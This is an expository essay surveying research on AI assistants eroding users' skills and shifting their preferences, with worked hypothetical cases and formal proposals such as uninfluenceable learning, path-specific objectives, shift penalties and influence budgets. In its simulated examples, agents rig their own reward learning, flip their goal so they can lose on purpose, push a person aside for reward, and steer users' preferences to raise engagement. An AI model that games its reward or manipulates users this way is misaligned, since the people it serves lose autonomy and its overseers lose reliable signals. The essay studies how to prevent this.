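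Expectations can change quickly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, and the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper links this to lost skill, but the share would also have risen if the tools had simply got better. Employees who join after the change never have the skill, so they have nothing to compare the assistant's report with. Each year, fewer people can compare the two ways of working, even if no individual gets any worse.

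*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process for whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI systems take over these roles, that need disappears, and people lose much of their influence. The argument applies even if no one loses a skill, since an employer can replace a worker who is as good as ever.

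Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture bears most directly on preferences. Culture both reflects and shapes what people want. Until now, ideas and customs could spread only through people, which limited how harmful they could become, because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems create, select and spread much of a culture, a custom no longer needs people to thrive. People might then come to want things, including more reliance on AI, partly because those wants spread well among machines. The claim is speculative, and the only early example they offer is Sydney, a moody character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became famous online and later proved easy to draw out of unrelated models. They say it did little harm.

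They also describe pressures that don't depend on culture changing what people want. Opting out becomes harder when others live their social and cultural lives through AI systems, and it may become impossible, much as people can hardly deal with a legal system without lawyers. Firms and individuals also have less reason to invest in a skill that they expect machines to take over, so the skill may decline before the machines are good enough to replace it. Dana's employer, for example, might stop training people to write reports because it expects AI to take over the task.

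Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence on the states around them, though their art and connections are in some ways flourishing. People could become relatively disempowered while endorsing every change they noticed.

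Tomašev and colleagues show how high use can hide such a problem. In their simulation, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold, whether or not those values suit the world. After a severe shock, strongly influenced people's values stayed out of date, but they kept using their assistants because the match remained. They call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides any mismatch that might have put users off. The trap follows from the simulation's assumption about what drives use, and real people do abandon tools that serve them badly. But a company that judged its assistant by how much people used it would miss the problem.

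### Could people get the ability back?

Marek can always recover, because his skill never quite reaches zero and writing restores it. He just isn't willing to do what recovery requires. But recovery is only possible if practice works. In the model, each report he writes multiplies his skill by 1.25. This rate depends on someone being able to tell him what is wrong with his drafts. If nobody at the charity can, and each report improves his skill by only 5%, he would need to write 39 reports instead of 9 before his own were better than the assistant's. For a society, the equivalent would be losing its teachers and experienced practitioners as well as its habit of practising.

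People also have to notice the loss and be able to act on it. The charity's trustees might discover that nobody understands the budget and still be unable to do without the assistant for long enough to learn. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible because institutions would no longer depend on people. A government funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, and those companies can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion in their own favour. People who relearned everything would still have to persuade these institutions. An irreversible loss of influence is much less certain than a person's ability to lose the habit of writing reports, and nobody has tested whether it would happen.

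### What would refute the argument

The argument predicts that users will be satisfied, so high satisfaction can't refute it. But it would be unfair to count both satisfaction and complaints as evidence for it. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring what people can do.

The most direct test would be to assign people at random to use an assistant for a year, then measure how well they work without it and how fast they recover with practice. If their ability held up, or came back within days, step 4 would fail for that kind of work. If they lost one skill but gained others that served their goals better, they would have changed but not become less capable.

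People might also notice the loss, as the financial professionals did and as participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described. This counts against the strongest form of step 5, in which approval and awareness both fail to reveal the loss. But noticing a loss doesn't stop it, and someone whose confidence has dropped may rely on the assistant even more. A user could rate every report highly and still say, if asked, that she couldn't have written any of them. The argument requires only that her rating doesn't reveal the loss, and these findings don't contradict that.

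The feedback between skill and reliance can be tested separately. Becker and Murphy's theory and Huang and Vishnoi's model both predict that people will split into light and heavy users, with few in between, and that small early differences will determine which group someone joins. Becker and Murphy think cigarette and cocaine use follow this pattern, while alcohol use is spread more evenly because fewer people find it addictive. If reliance on assistants were also spread evenly, and people moved back and forth as their workloads changed, Marek's path would be unusual, and an ordinary busy spring would be unlikely to make anyone lose their skill.

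## Ways to limit an assistant's influence on preferences

Trials long enough to show whether assistants wear down people's abilities would take a year or more, and developers are training assistants now. Safety training and judge filters help against recognisably harmful replies, but Marek's assistant never gave one. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to train systems that gain nothing by changing the people they serve, or that can change them only up to a limit. Users may also be able to do some of the steering themselves. None of the five papers proposing the methods below tested them on real people. Three report small simulations and two contain only mathematics.

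### Learning a person's wishes without steering them

An assistant that learns what its user wants while working for them can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will value whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so it earns 10 points if the parent says "banker", while becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent says "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, and so picks the career while appearing to take advice. This holds even if asking the mother loses the child a point, because 9 points is still more than 1, although the lost point makes asking her the worse choice by the standards of either career.

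Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the system's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to what it learns on average:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete record of actions and observations, and $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions the system might hold after that record.

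An unriggable process can still give a program a reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses its goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be a white win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by pressing it, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

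Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is a way the world might be, and $P(R \mid \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is the right reward function in that world. If the child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, but its reward functions may be ones nobody would have chosen, such as 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

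Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the system aim at what it would have learned by following some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a note in an envelope. A system told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour can write its own note. If it is told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on, writing a note doesn't change its goal.

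Each kind of learner controlled a robot in a simulated grid, where it could collect money or a stethoscope and visit either parent first. The mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked. It stayed undecided and took the money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the correct goal. The learner with the default policy went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Similarly, an assistant could avoid asking Dana whether she still wants to learn, because a yes would commit it to the harder work of coaching her.

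For an assistant, the fixed default would be its own absence, much as under natural-shifts reward, so it would gain nothing by flattering Dana or wording its questions to get a convenient answer. This could even protect Marek, who would still want to write if the assistant had been absent, though it would do so by refusing the drafts he now asks for. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers would have to settle a great deal in advance. People would then lose much of the ability they expect to have to correct an assistant as they go.

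### Giving no credit for changing the person

A developer could instead let the assistant adapt to its user but exclude from its score anything it gains by changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what we want and deliberate action can easily do harm.

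They draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control its user's preferences if a path of arrows runs from its action through those preferences to its reward. The method cuts that path when it calculates the score for an action $a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathcal{U}(a,\ \pi,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

This is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $Z$ changes as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. The developer can estimate how $Z$ would have changed by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assuming that preferences stay as they are.

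In the first test, a simulated agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed put. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, so it can still respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause.

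In Dana's case, this method removes the advantage that writing all her reports had under real-time reward. If the calculation holds her January ratings fixed, coaching scores higher, as it does under initial reward. But unlike initial reward, this method would let the assistant write her reports if she came to dislike writing for reasons other than the assistant's influence.

The second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked their recommendations came back more often, and everyone became more interested in the topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Good recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their tastes whether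 or not training rewards the change. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes a system safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad, and they say this is hard to prove.

Marek's dependence is a side effect of this kind, so the method would not stop it, and it might even remove a reason to prevent it. Suppose the developer treats Marek's skill as delicate, and each month's score is what that month's report is worth to him. He has just handed two reports over to the assistant. If the assistant also drafts the third, the score is 7. If Marek writes it himself, the score is 6.4 this month, 8 next month and 10 after that, so ordinary training with a long horizon would favour handing the work back. The path-specific objective leaves out the effect on his skill, so it favours drafting. A month later his skill is lower, and the objective favours drafting by a wider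 margin.

Leaving skill off the list of delicate things is also dangerous. If the developer's reward measures use rather than the worth of the reports, the assistant gets more reward when Marek is less skilled and so relies on it more. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a moral choice. They did not treat users' loyalty as delicate, on the grounds that a service may fairly build loyalty by being good, and their method, as intended, did not slow the growth of loyalty. Loyalty earned by good service is very close to the dependence at issue in Marek's case.

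The method also gives no credit for welcome changes. A tutoring program trained this way could earn reward for Priya's correct answers but none for the effects of her coming to like mathematics. Outside simulations, the developer usually can't measure the effects along one path by experiment, except over a single step.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change users. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop with the new system.

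The company also has to say which changes worry it. Since nobody can list every bad change, the researchers name two developments that they roughly trust, and steer the recommender towards items that would also appeal to users who had developed in those ways. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would happen with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The training objective becomes:

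$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0, \pi) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}}, \pi)\right]$$

The three terms measure how engaging the chosen items are under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with the random recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. The sum combines three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues later compared, namely real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward.

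In the simulation, users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The researchers gave the three terms equal weight.

| Simulated recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
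| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences towards one spot, where they chose items their earlier selves would have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company would probably not consider small. The penalised recommender's higher total is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that total. A more useful result is that the method still worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves. That model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

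For Dana, writing every report scores 34 on the first term and 10 on each of the others, while coaching scores 30 on all three. Coaching scores higher overall if the weights on the other two terms add up to more than 0.2. But if the developer introduces the penalty in September, Dana's initial preferences are already those of someone who delegates. With equal weights, writing every report then scores 96 and coaching scores 55.

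Unlike the path-specific objective, the penalty applies to every shift from the baseline, including side effects. It could therefore limit honest dependence, but only if the developer measures the right preference. Marek's idea of a good report never changed, so a penalty on changes in how he rates reports would be zero, while a penalty on changes in his wish to write them himself would be large. In the recommender study, "preferences" means whatever explains a user's choices at the moment, and the researchers accept that this misses longer-term wishes. They say that nobody should want a system that keeps people as they are. A heavy penalty would also count against good coaching, as constrained real-time reward would.

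### A budget for changing someone

Kanwal and Tran treat preference change as natural and set limits on it instead of a price. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing but may use only policies that satisfy a set of constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

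$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at each step. Suppose Dana's wish to write starts at 1 and falls by 1/8 each month, while without the assistant it would have stayed at 1. By the end of the eighth month, the monthly gaps between the two add up to 4.5. A budget of 2 would run out in the sixth month, so the assistant would have had to change its behavior before then.

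Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so it allows a sudden change if the change is small enough. The total also keeps growing for as long as a gap lasts, even if nothing more changes. A gap of 0.1 would use up a budget of 2 in twenty months, whether or not Dana was glad of it. Because the constraint compares averages, it can also miss large changes. If an assistant were equally likely to make a lukewarm writer love writing or abandon it, her expected preference might not change at all, and the constraint would not protect her. The unriggable chess program exploits a similar difference between the average and individual cases.

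A second constraint is reflective endorsement, the test that the assistant passes in Dana's case whether it coaches her or writes every report. As a formula, it limits her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events $\tau$, judged by her final preferences:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\ \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

The assistant passes both times because it has shaped $\theta_T$, the user's state when she judges it. Kanwal and Tran say that her judgements over a longer window could be used instead, but she would be using the assistant throughout that window too. The budget helps somewhat, because a user who has moved only a little from the baseline judges more independently. But a tight budget also rules out large changes that a person wants.

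Marek would pass the endorsement test and eventually use up the budget. The assistant would then have to stop drafting reports for him even though he is content with them, which gives up a lot of helpfulness to enforce a limit somebody chose. Another constraint, which requires the system to preserve people's ability to shape their own future when it is unsure what they want, looks better suited to him. But by the time he has lost the skill, he asks for a draft every month without hesitation, so the system has little reason to be unsure.

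Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and they report no experiments. They suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant someone uses every day would face stricter limits than a tool they use twice a year.

### Steering by users

People already try to train the systems they use, for instance by skipping a video to see fewer like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this succeeds. In the model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The platform earns more from longer engagement, and can offer either a tempting item that holds everyone longer or a more rewarding one that is better for this user. Shirali's examples include a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming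 them, even if this delays their progress.

Refusing the tempting item reveals what kind of user she is, but she loses whatever she would have got from it. If enough users resemble her, mild reluctance is enough to steer the platform. If other users have led it to favour the tempting item, she has to refuse every time, and this is worthwhile only if:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

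Here $r_b$ is what she gets from the rewarding item, $r_a$ is what she gets from the tempting one, and $\gamma$ is how much she values the next interaction relative to the current one. The left side is roughly how many interactions ahead she looks. If the items are worth 10 and 8 to her, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead, and if they are worth 10 and 9, more than 10. A less patient user accepts the tempting item every time, which benefits the platform.

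A small button for showing disinterest lets a user reveal her wishes without refusing so much, which helps even if pressing it is a burden. Suppose the items are worth 10 and 8 to her, the tempting one holds her attention twice as long, and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 1. She then has to look only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of 5. Dana's assistant could have a "help me do it myself" button, which would cost the developer little to add.

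By this formula, Dana should have had no trouble steering in January. She rated coaching 6 and a finished report 2, so she needed to look only a month and a half ahead. But Shirali assumes that what is rewarding for a user stays fixed while she steers, and that she knows what it is. Dana's ratings changed before she had much reason to object, and after that the option the platform favours suited her. Marek never gets an offer he would want to refuse. Steering therefore helps users who can tell that they are getting the wrong thing, but it does little about dependence among users who get what they want every month.

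| Method | Does it stop honest dependence like Marek's? | What helpfulness it gives up | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenceable learning | Possibly, by overruling what he asks for now | Learning from corrections during use | Simulated grid |
| Path-specific objective | No | Credit for changes people welcome | Simulated grid and recommender |
| Penalty for shifts | Only if it tracks his wish to write | About 30% of engagement in the simulation, and some welcome changes | Simulated recommender |
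| Budget for change | Yes, once the budget runs out | Help that a contented person asks for | On paper only |
| Steering by users | No | Little by the assistant, but users forgo some help while they steer | On paper only |

### Finding out what people would want without assistants

All of these methods except steering by users can require an estimate of how someone's preferences would have developed without the assistant. In a simulation, researchers can simulate the same person again with the assistant switched off. This estimate has always been hard to make for real people, and it becomes harder once nearly everyone uses an assistant.

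Suppose ten companies sell similar assistants, and each estimates what Dana would want without its own product. She would have used one of the other nine and stopped writing anyway, so each company can truthfully report that it had almost no influence on her. Yet if none of the products existed, she would still be drafting her own reports. Imagining that only Dana has no assistant doesn't help either, because her manager would still set deadlines suited to people who have one. The baseline that matters is a world without assistants, which nobody can observe. Records from before assistants existed will become less useful over time, because people's wishes would have changed anyway. The random recommender has no good equivalent either, since an assistant that replied at random would be a nuisance.

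A company could withhold its assistant from a randomly chosen group of users. Comparing this holdout group with other users would show the product's average effect, which is useful for setting a penalty or a budget, but not what a particular user such as Dana would have wanted without it. Some members would switch to a competitor, and those who depend most on assistants would be the most likely to drop out, as METR found when programmers declined to do half their work without AI. The remaining members would therefore probably make the effect look too small. Keeping the group for years would also be unfair to its members if assistants are as useful as their users believe.

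Periods without the assistant are easier to arrange. Kanwal and Tran mention a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. So a break can reveal effects even when most other people keep using a product. But people start the break with preferences that the product has already shaped. After ten handovers, Marek would have to write nine reports before his own were better than the assistant's. During a month's break he would be slow, frustrated and eager to have the assistant back, and a company could easily take this as proof of how much he values it. The break would have to last about as long as it takes to recover the skill.

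Withholding a feature is more practical than withholding the whole assistant. A developer could randomly assign users to get ready-made paragraphs whenever they are stuck or only on request, and compare a year later how much each group wants to write. Both groups would face the same deadlines and competing products, and the developer would learn about a choice it controls. But the comparison can't detect an effect that both versions share. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, sadness about losing access rose in every group. To detect shared effects, researchers would have to assign whole organisations or towns to go without assistants, at great expense, and even those would deal with outsiders who use them.

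Kanwal and Tran point out that the right baseline also depends on the setting. For an educational program, it might be a human tutor, whom everyone expects to change a pupil. They add that doing nothing is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction. The tutor example suggests an observable baseline for Marek, namely how people change when a capable secretary drafts their reports. The assistant caused him to lose interest in writing compared with having no help, but it may have had no effect compared with having a secretary.
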